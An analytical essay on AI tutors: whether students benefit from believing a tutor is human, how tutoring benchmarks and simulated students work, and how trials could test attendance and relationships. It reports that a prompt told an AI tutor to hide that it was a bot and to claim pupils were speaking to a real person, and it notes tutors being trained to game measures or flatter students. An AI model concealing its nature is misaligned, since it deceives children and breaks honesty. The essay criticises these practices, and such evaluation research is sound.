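Students can also make an effort for something they know is software. In *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect* (Chase, Chin and colleagues, 2009), eighth-graders learned biology with Betty's Brain, a program in which students teach a computer character that reasons from what they have taught it. All the students used the same software, but those who believed they were teaching the character made more effort to learn than those who were learning for themselves. However, teaching a character is a different relationship from being accountable to a tutor.

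### What comparisons of human and AI feedback add

Label experiments cover a few narrow situations, but many more studies have compared actual human and AI feedback. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 of them, with 4,813 students. On tests or tasks completed after the feedback, students who received AI feedback did 0.25 SD better than those who received human feedback, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.60. Students rated AI feedback 0.20 SD lower than human feedback, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.27.

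Neither difference is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that AI and human feedback are equivalent, because the intervals are wide enough to include a useful performance advantage for AI and a marked dislike of it. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Kaliisa and colleagues didn't average the effects on motivation, engagement and similar outcomes because they varied too much.

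Most of the 41 studies were about older software. Only five used generative AI, while 20 used rule-based programs such as grammar checkers. Thirty-three were about language and writing. Students rated AI feedback somewhat more favourably in more recent studies. That trend comes from only about a dozen articles, but it suggests that attitudes to an AI label may change as students get used to better systems.

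In these studies, feedback usually differs in both source and content, so hiding the source helps isolate the effect of the content. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* reports that Er and colleagues (2025) gave students in a Java programming course feedback from either their instructor or GPT-4 without saying which. Students found the instructor's feedback more useful and improved their assignments more with it. Because they weren't told the source, the instructor's comments were probably better.

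### What the Eedi trial leaves out

The Eedi trial also hid the source of the messages, and a human tutor checked each of LearnLM's drafts before the pupil saw it. The trial therefore tests the quality of the messages, but it can't show what would happen if pupils knew that no person was reading what they typed.

According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, LearnLM's prompt gave it a tutor's name, such as Claire, and told it not to let students know that it was a bot. The prompt also supplied replies for rude pupils, including a reminder that they were "speaking to a real person". That was at least partly true because a tutor checked each message, but a company that removed the tutor and kept the prompt would be lying to children.

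It would also give up something the trial can't measure. The essay experiment suggests that pupils who already have to correct a mistake in class might do nearly as well knowing they are talking to an AI, but the virtual-reality experiments suggest they could lose more. None of these experiments involved 13- to 15-year-olds in a maths lesson, so finding out would take another trial with the same messages, honestly labelled.

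### An honest tutor or a convincing friend

If students benefit partly from believing that a person is there, an AI tutor that is honest about what it is can't provide that part of the benefit. An AI tutor that pretended to be human might provide it for as long as students believed it. But suspicion alone makes messages seem less supportive, so widespread deception could also hurt human tutors who work by text chat. Students in the two-tutor experiment were already wondering whether their human tutor was an AI.

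EU law doesn't allow providers to pass off an AI tutor as a person. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that users are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The Act's preamble adds that providers should take account of the needs of groups who are vulnerable because of their age. This is relevant to tutoring because an eight-year-old may not realize a tutor is an AI even when it would be obvious to an adult.

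This duty requires disclosure that the tutor is an AI, but it doesn't restrict most of the tutor's behavior. A tutor that introduces itself as an AI in September can still tell Ruben in October that it missed him. The Act limits one relational function more directly by barring schools from using AI to infer students' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI tutor in a European school may respond to short, irritable messages, but it may not watch a student through the camera to see whether he is getting frustrated.

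In its product safety standards for generative AI, which it extended in January 2026, the UK Department for Education asks developers to avoid making products seem like people and to guard against pupils becoming emotionally dependent on them. Unlike the European duty, the standards are guidance for suppliers and schools, not law.

The line they draw is workable for much of what a tutor says. A program can have a record that supports "You weren't here on Thursday" or "you said the same about fractions", but "I was worried about you" claims a feeling. Ruben's human tutor can say all three truthfully, while an LLM tutor can truthfully say only the first two. A developer could do a lot with those two, since remembering and following up don't require pretending to have feelings.

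There is good reason to worry about dependence, though direct evidence from tutoring is thin. People readily treat computers as social partners, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Lipnevich and Smith cite research in which people were polite to computers and got angry with them, and talked to them while denying that computers have feelings. They also cite a study in which a computer's praise raised students' motivation.

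It is less clear how attached students become to AI that helps them learn. In interviews by Annamalai and colleagues, some students valued ChatGPT for companionship without social pressure, while others found it hard to engage emotionally with a chatbot. In studies comparing classes with and without AI, students with AI felt more autonomous and competent, but their sense of relatedness rose much less. Most of the Tennessee students barely wrote to Khanmigo, which suggests that indifference is a more common problem with AI maths tutors than attachment.

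That could change if developers solve low use by making tutors more personal. A tutor that remembers everything, is always available and never gets tired of a student would probably appeal most to students with few other people to talk to. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* suggests human tutors could be especially valuable for those same students. A company that measures success in minutes of use has little reason to notice when a student is talking to the tutor instead of to other people. The experiments described here lasted an hour or two at most, or used software that wasn't designed to act as a friend, so they don't show how often this would happen.

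### Some students prefer a tutor who can't judge them

Although the human label has mostly looked like an advantage so far, some students ask questions more freely when they think the tutor isn't a person. One student in the two-tutor experiment said of the AI, "I feel like I could make so many mistakes and it wouldn't judge." Fear of looking incompetent is a long-established reason for not asking for help, and it is probably strongest among students who are behind.

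In the essay experiment, students whose first drafts had scored lowest and who received detailed comments from the "instructor" averaged 72.1 if they also saw their grade and 77.2 if they didn't. With comments from the "computer", the low scorers did better when they saw the grade, averaging 75.5 instead of 72.1. Lipnevich and Smith suggest that weak students can take a bad grade more easily from a computer. Each of these groups had only about 20 students, so the experiment needs repeating, but the result fits what students say about being judged.

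An older workplace experiment they cite had a similar result. Employees processing subscriptions trusted the same feedback more, and performed better, when it came from a computer instead of their supervisor. A supervisor's comments may make people wonder what she thinks of them, which takes their attention off the work.

However, students may still not ask questions even when no one will judge them, as the low use of Khanmigo in Tennessee shows. Privacy probably helps mainly students who already have a question but are too embarrassed to ask it.

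It also conflicts with accountability, which depends on somebody seeing what the student does. If an adult can read every message, Ruben has a reason to keep working, but he may be less willing to admit that he still doesn't understand why 9z + 1 isn't 10z. A school could keep the conversation private and show the adult only whether he had done Thursday's problems. He could then ask the AI the same question five times and still have to answer to a person if he didn't turn up.

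## What do current evaluations of AI tutors measure, and what do they miss?

Trials with real students can take months, so developers mostly rely on quicker evaluations of what a tutor writes. A teacher or another language model scores a reply or a short conversation against a list of qualities. Some researchers also use a language model in place of the student. Companies publish figures on how many people use and like their product.

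### Marking a single reply

The BEA 2025 shared task was a competition to build programs that grade AI tutors' replies automatically. *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025), one team's entry, reproduces the marking scheme. A grader answers "yes", "to some extent" or "no" to each of four questions about whether the tutor has identified a mistake, pointed to its location, given correct and relevant guidance, and made clear what the student should do next. Suppose a tutor tells Ruben that his mistake is in the line 10z = 28 and asks him to work out 9z + 1 and 10z when z is 2. That reply would probably get four yeses whether or not Ruben read it.

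Benchmarks, which give many models the same test, work similarly. According to *MathTutorBench* (2025), a small dataset called MRBench labels tutors' replies on eight criteria, such as whether they offer guidance or tell the student the answer. *MathTutorBench* uses a trained model to score scaffolding, which means helping students towards an answer without giving it to them. Its developers checked how often scoring models rated an expert teacher's reply higher than a novice's.

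The largest of these benchmarks comes from Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), in *TutorBench*, collected 1,490 conversations in six science and maths subjects at high-school level, more than half of them with a picture of the student's work. The model being tested writes the next reply, which may be a new explanation, feedback on a solution or a hint. In one item that Srinivasa and colleagues reproduce, a student has to find the mean and standard deviation of the weekly study hours of 30 classmates and has got stuck partway. The rubric for the hint includes these criteria:

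| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reveals the final answer (2.74) | −5 |
| Explains that the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation in the original units | 5 |
| Uses clear formatting, such as headers | 1 |

A reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive weight. The reply in the example told the student to multiply hours by students for all five groups and asked whether the 9-hour and 12-hour groups were in the calculation, but it didn't mention the square root. If these were the only criteria and the grader accepted the reply's numbered list as clear formatting, it would score 1 out of 6. A well-formatted reply that explained the square root but also gave away the answer would get the same score. A human tutor might reasonably leave the square root until the student had the right mean, but the benchmark has no later turn in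 which to bring it up.

This affects products that wait for the student to respond. OpenAI's study mode, a version of ChatGPT for learning, scored 46.9% on TutorBench, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5 without it. Srinivasa and colleagues found that study mode often stopped partway to ask the student a question, and they acknowledge that TutorBench is unsuitable for such partial replies. But study mode's complete replies also met fewer criteria than GPT-5's, so partial replies don't explain the whole gap.

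In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Spark led Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard with 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 55.7%. The leaderboard included none of the strongest models of late 2026. The benchmark's developers kept only conversations on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't show what share of ordinary tutoring a model gets right. The page's description of the earlier top score, 55.7%, as failing nearly half of the essential criteria for tutoring is therefore misleading.

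The grader is also a language model, Claude Sonnet 4. It agreed with human experts 78% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (75%). Specific criteria, such as whether a reply contains the number 2.74, are easier to grade than criteria about feelings. *TutorBench* (Siegel, 2025) describes an "emotional component" in its rubrics, which covers how well a model responds to signs of confusion or frustration. These signs are in the text the model receives, so the benchmark can't test whether a model would notice that a student had stopped typing.

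### Students who refuse or withdraw

Most benchmarks present a cooperative student. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) instead draws on 300 published case studies of students who resisted work, got upset, lost focus or had other difficulties. Language models turned these into 923 short conversations, each ending with the student's difficult behaviour. The model being tested writes either the tutor's next reply or a plan for the following weeks. Another model checks whether the reply or plan matches at least one approach that worked for the student in the case study.

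Claude Opus 4.7 did best, succeeding in 55.8% of cases. Its success rate was 67.0% on immediate replies but only 43.3% on longer plans, where no other model did better. A failed item doesn't prove that the answer was bad, since the model may have suggested a sensible approach that the original teacher never tried. The benchmark comes closer than the others to measuring relational functions, because it tests what a model would do when the student is fed up. But nobody carries out the multi-week plans, so the benchmark can't show whether the student would come back.

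### Teachers compare 210 pairs of conversations

People can also judge whole conversations without knowing who the tutor was. For *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 35 online workers who reported teaching experience. The workers read 210 pairs of conversations about school maths problems, one with a human tutor and one with an LLM tutor. Five workers judged each pair, choosing which tutor was more engaging, which was more empathetic, which was more concise and which was better at scaffolding.

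The LLM tutor got more votes than the human on all four qualities, but the margins were small. On empathy, 80% of the raters chose the LLM more often than the human. It averaged 0.65 more votes than the human out of five per pair, which would be a split of about 57% to 43% if there were no ties. On engagement, its lead was 0.25 votes, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The raters often disagreed with each other.

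The comparison used an older language model, not real students, to play a student with a particular misconception for both the human and AI tutors. The human tutors knew that they were typing to a machine, which gave them little reason to be kind to it, and their messages contained typing errors that the raters may have disliked. The raters saw only the first five turns, so a tutor who became warmer later got no credit for it.

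Three language models judged the same pairs and overwhelmingly favoured the LLM tutor, and their ratings correlated little with the human raters' ratings. Using a model as the only judge of empathy is therefore risky, even though model graders do well on specific checklists.

Even a careful human rater can't judge how the messages would feel to a student. The raters weren't stuck on the problem or afraid of looking stupid, and they could compare two tutors side by side. They also didn't know that one tutor was an LLM, whereas students in label experiments tended to see the same kind of help as less caring when they thought it came from an AI. A rater might find the tutor's reminder to Ruben about fractions ordinary or even a little sharp, but it matters to him because she was there and turned out to be right.

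Whether a student comes back next week is a separate question from how he experiences the tutor. He might find her kind but miss a session because he has no lift home, or find her rather strict but come because she'll ask where he was. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* notes that students' experience of support may influence their willingness to seek help. That link is plausible, but a rating of the transcript measures neither the student's experience nor what he does next.

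### The student who never leaves

In the evaluations described so far, somebody fixes the length of the conversation in advance, and the student can't end it sooner.

| Evaluation | Who writes the student's part | When it ends | Who scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasa and colleagues | Human experts, with help from a language model | After the tutor's next reply | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| *TutorCaseBench* | A language model, from case studies | After one reply or written plan | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
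| Pal Chowdhury and colleagues | A language model with a set misconception | Readers see five turns | People with teaching experience |

*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that students followed the tutor's guidance less with real chatbots than in benchmarks. It analysed 9,490 chats from four tutoring benchmarks and five educational chatbots in real use, scoring how much the tutor guided the student and how far the student went along with it. In the benchmarks, the tutor opens with a prepared question and the student usually follows its hints until the problem is solved. In the real chats, students started the conversation, decided what to ask and stopped when they liked. In one example, the chatbot kept giving hints until the student demanded the answer, then gave it.

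Neagu and colleagues argue that ignoring hints isn't always bad, because the student may want something else from the chat. A student checking a formula the night before an exam doesn't need a series of leading questions. They also suggest that students find it easy to ignore a chatbot because nobody will think them rude. A benchmark that scores a tutor for asking good questions, but not for whether students answer them, would have rated Khanmigo highly for conversations that most students in Tennessee rarely had.

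In current evaluations, the tutor also usually has no history with the student. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, describes two benchmarks that try to change this. LongTutor tests whether a model can use a long record of a student's work to diagnose and teach, and EduClaw-Bench has a tutor work repeatedly with one simulated learner. Both can show whether a tutor remembers what matters, but not whether a real student would care that it remembered.

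### Can a simulated student lose interest?

If benchmarks have trouble using real students, they could use simulated students that give up, but even ordinary students are hard to simulate. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used real chats between pupils and human tutors on Eedi's platform. They gave language models each conversation up to a certain point, asked for the student's next message, and compared it with what the student actually wrote.

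Models that were only prompted to act like students gave too many correct answers and went off topic too rarely. Real students wrote about four words per message, while one prompted version of GPT-4.1 wrote eleven. When a tutor invited a student to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", while a simulated student wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." When the real student made a mistake, prompted models made the same one only 1% to 3% of the time, unless they had seen a summary of the whole conversation. Models trained on real chats matched the students' style better but still made the same mistake only 5% to 8% of the time.

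The students simulated by the trained models also sounded alike, while some real students wrote a lot, some wrote very little, and some seemed helpless throughout. Scarlatos and colleagues did not measure emotion, partly because the students' short messages gave few signs of it.

In *Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors*, Meng and Lin (2026) used records from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, to identify students who were gaming the system (guessing quickly or relying on hints), wheel-spinning (repeatedly trying the same skill without mastering it) or off task. They then had language models imitate these behaviours, as well as engaged and mixed sessions.

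There was a trade-off between making the simulated students realistic and making them clearly match the intended type. A small model trained on records of real students came closer to their response times, but a classifier could identify which of the five types it was imitating only 30% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. GPT-4o, given only instructions, was identifiable 76% of the time, but its response times were less realistic. It may have produced something closer to a caricature of a bored student.

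Real disengagement is also hard to label. Two human coders agreed with each other on 21 of the sessions that Meng and Lin's rules classed as gaming, but they labeled only nine of these as gaming and seven as wheel-spinning. A student who guesses out of boredom and one who has no idea what to do can leave similar records, though they need different help.

Five AI tutors that worked with the simulated students ranked in the same order for every type of student, and their scores changed by only about 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. It seems more likely that the simulation and the grading failed to capture a difference than that the tutors coped well with disengaged students, because the grader, GPT-4o-mini, overrated tutors slightly more when the student was disengaged. Before Meng and Lin revised one criterion, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how relevant the tutor's replies were correlated only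 weakly (0.33) with people's ratings.

None of these simulated students could quit. Meng and Lin defined being off task as a pause of 5 to 30 minutes within a session, so the student always came back, and each simulated conversation ran for 10 or 20 turns. Simulating quitting would require records of when real students gave up for good and what different tutors had done just before. Adak and colleagues similarly argue that simulated students should be checked for how they react to different kinds of help, as well as for whether they sound like students.

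*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues, 2026) tested a university tutor in 14,143 simulated interactions with six types of learner. When eight master's students later used the tutor in class, their experience differed from what the simulation had predicted, but eight students are too few to measure how far off the predictions were.

### What students do, and whether they learn

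Companies have data on real students, but the figures they publish can be hard to interpret. Adak and colleagues write that systems like Khanmigo already reach millions of students, but that total doesn't show how often students write to the tutor. In the Tennessee trial, almost all the students tried the chat at least once, so a company could honestly have reported near-universal use, even though most students rarely turned to the chat after a mistake. The experiment by Bastani and colleagues showed that satisfaction scores can mislead too.

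*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) examined 10,235 pieces of code that students submitted while using AI tutors in a real course. Tutors whose feedback seemed similar in quality differed in how students engaged with it. A company that already stores students' work could measure this engagement without asking students anything.

The quality of a tutor's replies may also predict learning poorly. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, rated 14,637 replies to 203 students on a university AI course by how much direct help they gave. The ratings added little to predictions of the students' results in three later exams that already used their earlier achievement and behaviour in the chats. This is weak evidence against such ratings, however, because more than 95% of the replies either explained or solved the problem, so the ratings varied little.

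Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies of LLM tutoring by the strongest evidence each provided about learners:

| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| How one component or reply performs | 12 |
| Quality of the teaching in the tutor's messages | 49 |
| What happens next in the task or conversation | 17 |
| Learning gains in real students | 9 |
| Learning that lasts or transfers to new material | 1 |

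Only one of the 88 studies measured lasting or transferable learning, so at most one could have combined it with measures of dialogue quality and engagement. Adak and colleagues point out that some of the studies did not set out to test learning and only developed graders or simulated students. But even among the 62 studies that gave the tutor an explicit teaching strategy, only ten measured how much real students learned. Researchers therefore have little evidence on whether students keep using and learn from the tutors that score well for their dialogue.

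### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks can nevertheless identify bad AI tutors before children use them. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tested 11 small language models on 17 questions about a block-based programming tool for middle schools. Their accuracy ranged from 41% to 94%, and weaker models claimed the blocks could do things they couldn't. Some also wrote explanations far too long for middle schoolers. Size was a poor guide to quality, since one model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 77% overall and another with 30 billion scored 52%.

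In a quick check before their main study, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues tested GPT-4o's tutoring on 30 problems and found faults in six conversations. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer in one, and in the other five it told the student the right answer without checking that the student agreed. The researchers therefore chose a tutor with stricter controls.

Penalising tutors that give answers away is also well founded, given the harm that Bastani and colleagues found. Adak and colleagues describe tests in which a simulated student keeps pressing the tutor for the solution, as some real students do. The simulated student has to be persistent but doesn't need a realistic personality. Adak and colleagues also warn that once developers train a tutor to do well on a measure, its score can rise without students learning any more.

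Benchmarks are also much faster than trials. The Khanmigo trial took two years, and Khan Academy changed the product during that time. A developer can rerun a benchmark after every change and compare many models on the same conversations, including ones with students in distress. Researchers could not ethically upset hundreds of children to see how each model responded.

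## How should an AI tutor be tested for relational functions?

To find out what benchmarks miss, researchers have to watch real students who are free to stop using the tutor, over weeks and with a comparison group. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, warns in its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) that engagement data alone can't show whether a program improves learning or well-being. Usage still matters, because if a tutor's expectations or care make a difference, it should appear first in whether students come back.

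### What to record

| Measure | What researchers would count | What it misses | How a developer could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return without a reminder | Students who start an optional session in a week with no prompts | Whether they have a device and a quiet room | Streaks, prizes |
| Time to come back after a failed session | Days until the next session, after one that ended with an unsolved problem | Why a student stayed away | Easier problems, so that fewer sessions fail |
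| Help sought after an error | Mistakes after which the student asks a question or explains a step | Students who fix the mistake alone | Ready-made prompts to click |
| Effort on an unassisted task | Attempts and time on a hard problem that students may abandon | Differences in ability | Rehearsing that type of problem |
| Attendance | Planned sessions that students attended | The effect of the timetable | Counting a login as a session |
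| Relatedness and alliance scales | Students' ratings of their connection with the tutor | What students do next | Flattery |

Minutes online aren't in the table because a student can leave a window open. Robinson and colleagues preregistered two outcomes, minutes on the reading platform and the number of stories read, so a child who logged in and did nothing would add only to the minutes.

To measure unprompted return, researchers can switch off reminders for randomly chosen students in randomly chosen weeks. They should also switch off streaks, which count consecutive days of use and reset after a missed day. Streaks remind students to return and penalize them if they don't. A student who logs on to save a streak may answer a single easy question and leave.

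How long a student takes to return after a failure is closer to what Ruben's tutor was trying to change when she reminded him about fractions. If he gives up on an equation on Tuesday and returns on Thursday, his return time is two days. A classmate who never returns has no return time, and leaving her out of the average would make a tutor that drives students away look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of students who return within one week and within two. All the groups should also get the same problems, because students given easier ones will have fewer failures to recover from.

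A test that counts students' requests for help should also record what kind of help they want. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* distinguishes asking in order to understand from asking in order to get the answer. Google made a similar distinction in the Sierra Leone trial of Gemini. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that queries aimed at building skills rose from 68% in the first week to 90% in the last, while requests for solutions fell from 25% to 10%. But according to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers were trained to write the opening prompts that students typed, so these figures partly reflect what teachers wrote.

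The scales need the most care. Alliance scales come from psychotherapy research, where they measure whether client and therapist agree on their goals and how to reach them, and how strong their bond is. Researchers have checked scales like these on relationships between people, and the questions may mean something else when the tutor is an AI. A student who disagrees with "The tutor cares about me" may be stating a fact about software rather than complaining. Interviewing a few students about how they understood each question would catch this. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) includes such interviews among its methods.

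Even a sound scale measures only students' opinions. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* cites a review by van der Kleij and Lipnevich, who found limited and inconsistent evidence that students' views of feedback predict whether they use it or learn from it. An AI tutor that tells every student they are clever might score well without changing what they do or learn. I would trust a scale only where its scores correlate with something students do.

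### Two tutors that teach equally well

In this example with invented numbers, a school plans 40 hours of tutoring over a year. It has a human tutor and an AI tutor, and each raises scores by 0.0075 SD per hour attended, close to the rate for Khan Academy practice in Tennessee. Students attend 85% of the human tutor's sessions and 30% of the AI's.

gain = planned hours × share attended × gain per hour

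| | Human tutor | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Hours attended | 34 | 12 |
| Gain over the year | 0.255 SD | 0.09 SD |

The gap of 0.165 SD comes entirely from attendance and is about as large as the effect Kraft and colleagues expect from a large tutoring programme. To close the gap by teaching better, the AI would have to produce 2.8 times as much learning per hour. Raising its attendance from 30% to 45% would add 0.045 SD, as much as making every hour 50% more effective.

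The formula assumes every hour adds the same amount, but the first hours may add more than the last, and an hour a student attends reluctantly may add less. The rate also varies a lot between settings. Google and Fab AI estimate 0.016 SD per hour in Sierra Leone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.031, but a teacher led those lessons.

To measure how much of a real gap is due to attendance, a trial has to vary the follow-up deliberately and keep the teaching the same. Comparing students who came often with students who didn't can't show this. In *Artificial Intelligence in Remedial Education*, the analysis plan for the Khanmigo trial, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) decline to use their usage data for this kind of comparison, partly because the program itself may have changed which students were keen to use it.

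### Four groups

| Group | Who teaches | Who follows up |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | LLM tutor | Nobody |
| AI with prompts | The same LLM tutor | The software, with reminders, a message after a missed session and a chat that opens after a mistake |
| AI with check-ins | The same LLM tutor | A person who doesn't teach |
| Human tutor | A person | The same person |

Each comparison isolates something different, and each leaves something mixed in.

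| Comparison | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| AI with prompts and AI alone | What software gains by taking the initiative | Reminders, messages about absences and the chat that opens by itself |
| AI with check-ins and AI with prompts | What a person adds to follow-up | Accountability, liking the person, technical help, order in the room |
| Human tutor and AI with check-ins | What changes when a person also teaches | The tutor's skill, the pace, and a relationship that grows out of the teaching |
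| Human tutor and AI alone | The total difference between the two products | All of the above |

Comparing a person's check-ins with software prompts is the most useful test of relational functions, and the easiest to get wrong. The person and the software should contact students on the same occasions and have the same information, such as which sessions a student missed, or the person may do better only because she knew more. Every group needs someone to fix logins. Researchers should also record a sample of the check-ins to see whether the adults are teaching, because an adult who sees a child stuck on 9z + 1 will be tempted to explain it. In the trials by Robinson and colleagues, the helpers took up about half of each reading session, so the groups should have equal lesson time. Otherwise the trial will mix the effect of the check-ins with the effect of less lesson time.

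If every session is compulsory, all the groups will attend and the trial can't detect differences in how often students choose to return. If every session is optional, the AI groups may get too little tutoring for the trial to measure learning. A compromise of two compulsory sessions and one optional session a week, the same for every group, would let researchers measure both to some extent.

A label experiment could be run within the group that gets prompts. All the students would get the same software-written messages, except that half would be told a named teacher reads their replies and half would be told only the software does. Both statements would be true, so the experiment wouldn't require lying to children. It would test whether believing a person is involved matters when that person will see what the student does next, an explanation the virtual-reality experiments left open. The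 teacher would have to read without answering so that both halves get the same help.

All four groups have a tutor, so the design can rank the arrangements but can't show that any of them beats ordinary schooling. Adding a fifth group without a tutor would allow that comparison but require a quarter more students.

### How many students

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the numbers per group come from two formulas:

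attendance: 7.85 × [0.85 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30] ÷ 0.15² ≈ 118

learning: 2 × 7.85 × (share of variance that the pretest leaves unexplained) ÷ (effect in SD)²

The attendance formula gives the number of students needed to distinguish 85% attendance from 70% when researchers check attendance on one fixed day. Averaging attendance over many sessions would lower that number. Detecting a 0.10 SD difference in learning takes about 1,570 students per group, or about 630 if a pretest explains 60% of the variance in scores.

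Those figures assume that researchers assign students one by one. Often they assign whole classes, because students share what a chatbot says and because an adult in the room can't check in with only half of it. Students in one class resemble each other, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 students from different classes. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance, as the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. The number of students rises by a factor of

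1 + (class size − 1) × intraclass correlation.

Oreopoulos and Low estimated a correlation of 0.095 in Tennessee, where they assigned grades within schools. In Lucknow, India, classes in one private school network differ far more because the schools sort students by ability. Fab AI's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, the plan for a trial there with Google DeepMind, uses a correlation of 0.241.

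| To detect 0.10 SD, with a pretest that explains 60% | Students per group | Classes of 25 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Students assigned one by one | 630 | – |
| Classes assigned, correlation 0.095 | 2,070 | 83 |
| Classes assigned, correlation 0.241 | 4,270 | 171 |

A trial with four groups would need more than 8,000 students in about 330 classes, assuming the Tennessee correlation. Correcting for three planned comparisons adds about a third. Few funders will pay for that, which explains why existing trials settle for less. The Lucknow trial, with 240 classes and about 9,000 students, can reliably detect effects of 0.144 SD or more. The Khanmigo trial could detect effects of 3.8 percentile points a term or more, but the estimated effect was 1.3.

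Researchers can reduce the number of students they need by assigning small tutoring groups. For groups of four, the factor is only 1.3 at the Tennessee correlation, which gives about 810 students per arm. Researchers may need more if students whom a school groups for extra help resemble each other more than that correlation implies.

The length of the trial matters as much. In the invented example, a year with 40 planned hours produced a gap of 0.165 SD, which takes about 230 students per group to detect if researchers assign students individually. A term with 12 planned hours would produce a gap of only 0.05 SD, which would take about 2,500 students per group to detect. A short trial can therefore reasonably test whether students come back, but it is a poor way to measure how attendance affects learning.

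Eedi's *Launched* describes a trial near this limit. It lasts 12 weeks, uses a standardised test, and has four arms with 1,525 students in total from ten UK secondary schools. If Eedi assigns students individually and a pretest explains 60% of the variance in test scores, the trial can detect a difference of about 0.13 SD between two arms.

### Students who leave

The main result should be the intention-to-treat effect, because excluding students who stopped using a tutor would remove what the trial is designed to detect. Fab AI plans to report this effect first and the effect per hour of exposure second.

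But researchers can include everybody only if everybody takes the final test. Students who quit tutoring are usually still at school, so a test in an ordinary lesson will reach most of them, though not all. In Sierra Leone, 124 of the 1,547 students who took the first test (8%) did not take the last one, and another 214 joined partway through.

Students who miss the final test distort the comparison most when one group has more of them than the other. Suppose 90 of every 100 students with a human tutor take the test, but only 80 of every 100 with an AI. The extra ten missing from the AI group may be the ones who were struggling, in which case the AI group's average is too high. Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how much this could change the result. Researchers remove ten students from the human tutor's 90, first the ten with the highest scores and then the ten with the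 lowest, and recalculate the difference each time. The true effect on students who would have taken the test with either tutor lies between the two results, provided that everyone who took it with the AI would also have taken it with a human tutor.

If scores follow a bell curve, each trim moves the human tutor's average by about 0.21 SD. Fab AI will calculate these bounds only if the groups' losses differ by more than ten percentage points. That threshold looks too generous for a test of relational functions, because a gap of just under ten points could cause an error larger than the 0.144 SD that the trial can detect. Reporting the bounds every time would take almost no extra work.

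### Tests without the tutor, and tests for weaker students

Students should take the final test without any AI, and another a term later. A tutor may help students do well on this month's topic without helping them remember it, and any habit of working alone should show by the second test. The developer shouldn't write either test. For the Sierra Leone trial, an independent company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests, with half the questions on material from the trial period and half on broader or earlier maths. Google and Fab AI tested students only at the start and end of the programme, and they say longer research is still needed to study lasting effects.

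Some students may also gain much less than the average. In Sierra Leone, students who started one standard deviation (SD) higher in maths gained 0.195 SD more from the Gemini lessons. The average gain was 0.258 SD, so a student who started one SD below the average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation and weak reading held these students back. Students who struggle are also the least likely to open a tutor unprompted, so researchers should name them as a group of interest before the trial starts and report their attendance separately.

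If struggling students make up a third of the sample, detecting an effect of 0.10 SD among them takes nearly 1,900 students per group. Recruiting only struggling students, as the Tennessee researchers in effect did by working in remedial sessions, would reduce that to about 630.

### "No worse than a human tutor"

Companies will want to claim that their AI tutor matches a human tutor. A non-significant difference between the two can't support this, so researchers have to decide in advance how much worse the AI may be and still count as equivalent. The AI passes if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a larger shortfall.

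The result depends heavily on the choice of margin. A margin of 0.10 SD requires only 630 students per group, but if human tutoring in a large programme yields 0.16 SD, an AI tutor that yields 0.06 SD could be declared no worse. A margin of 0.05 SD is more defensible and requires about 2,500 students per group. Attendance should have its own margin. Showing that an AI tutor lowers attendance by no more than five percentage points from a base of 85% requires about 800 students per group.

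A badly run trial makes it easier to claim that an AI tutor is equivalent to a human one. If the human tutors miss sessions or change every month, their students may do no better than students with the AI. Readers should check that the human tutoring reached the attendance and gains of a good programme. A group without any tutor would also help, since matching human tutors who had no effect is little evidence that the AI works.

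### Watching for harm

In its review of AI in schools, the Stanford SCALE Initiative notes that causal studies have largely not examined students' social and emotional development. The Center for Global Development asks that even a minimal evaluation of users include at least one early-warning sign of harm. Three such signs seem essential for a tutor that tries to build a relationship.

An AI tutor could lead students to try less hard when they work alone, which the unassisted task already measures. If students with the AI tutor give up on a hard problem sooner than they did in September, and students in the other groups don't, the tutor is doing too much of the work.

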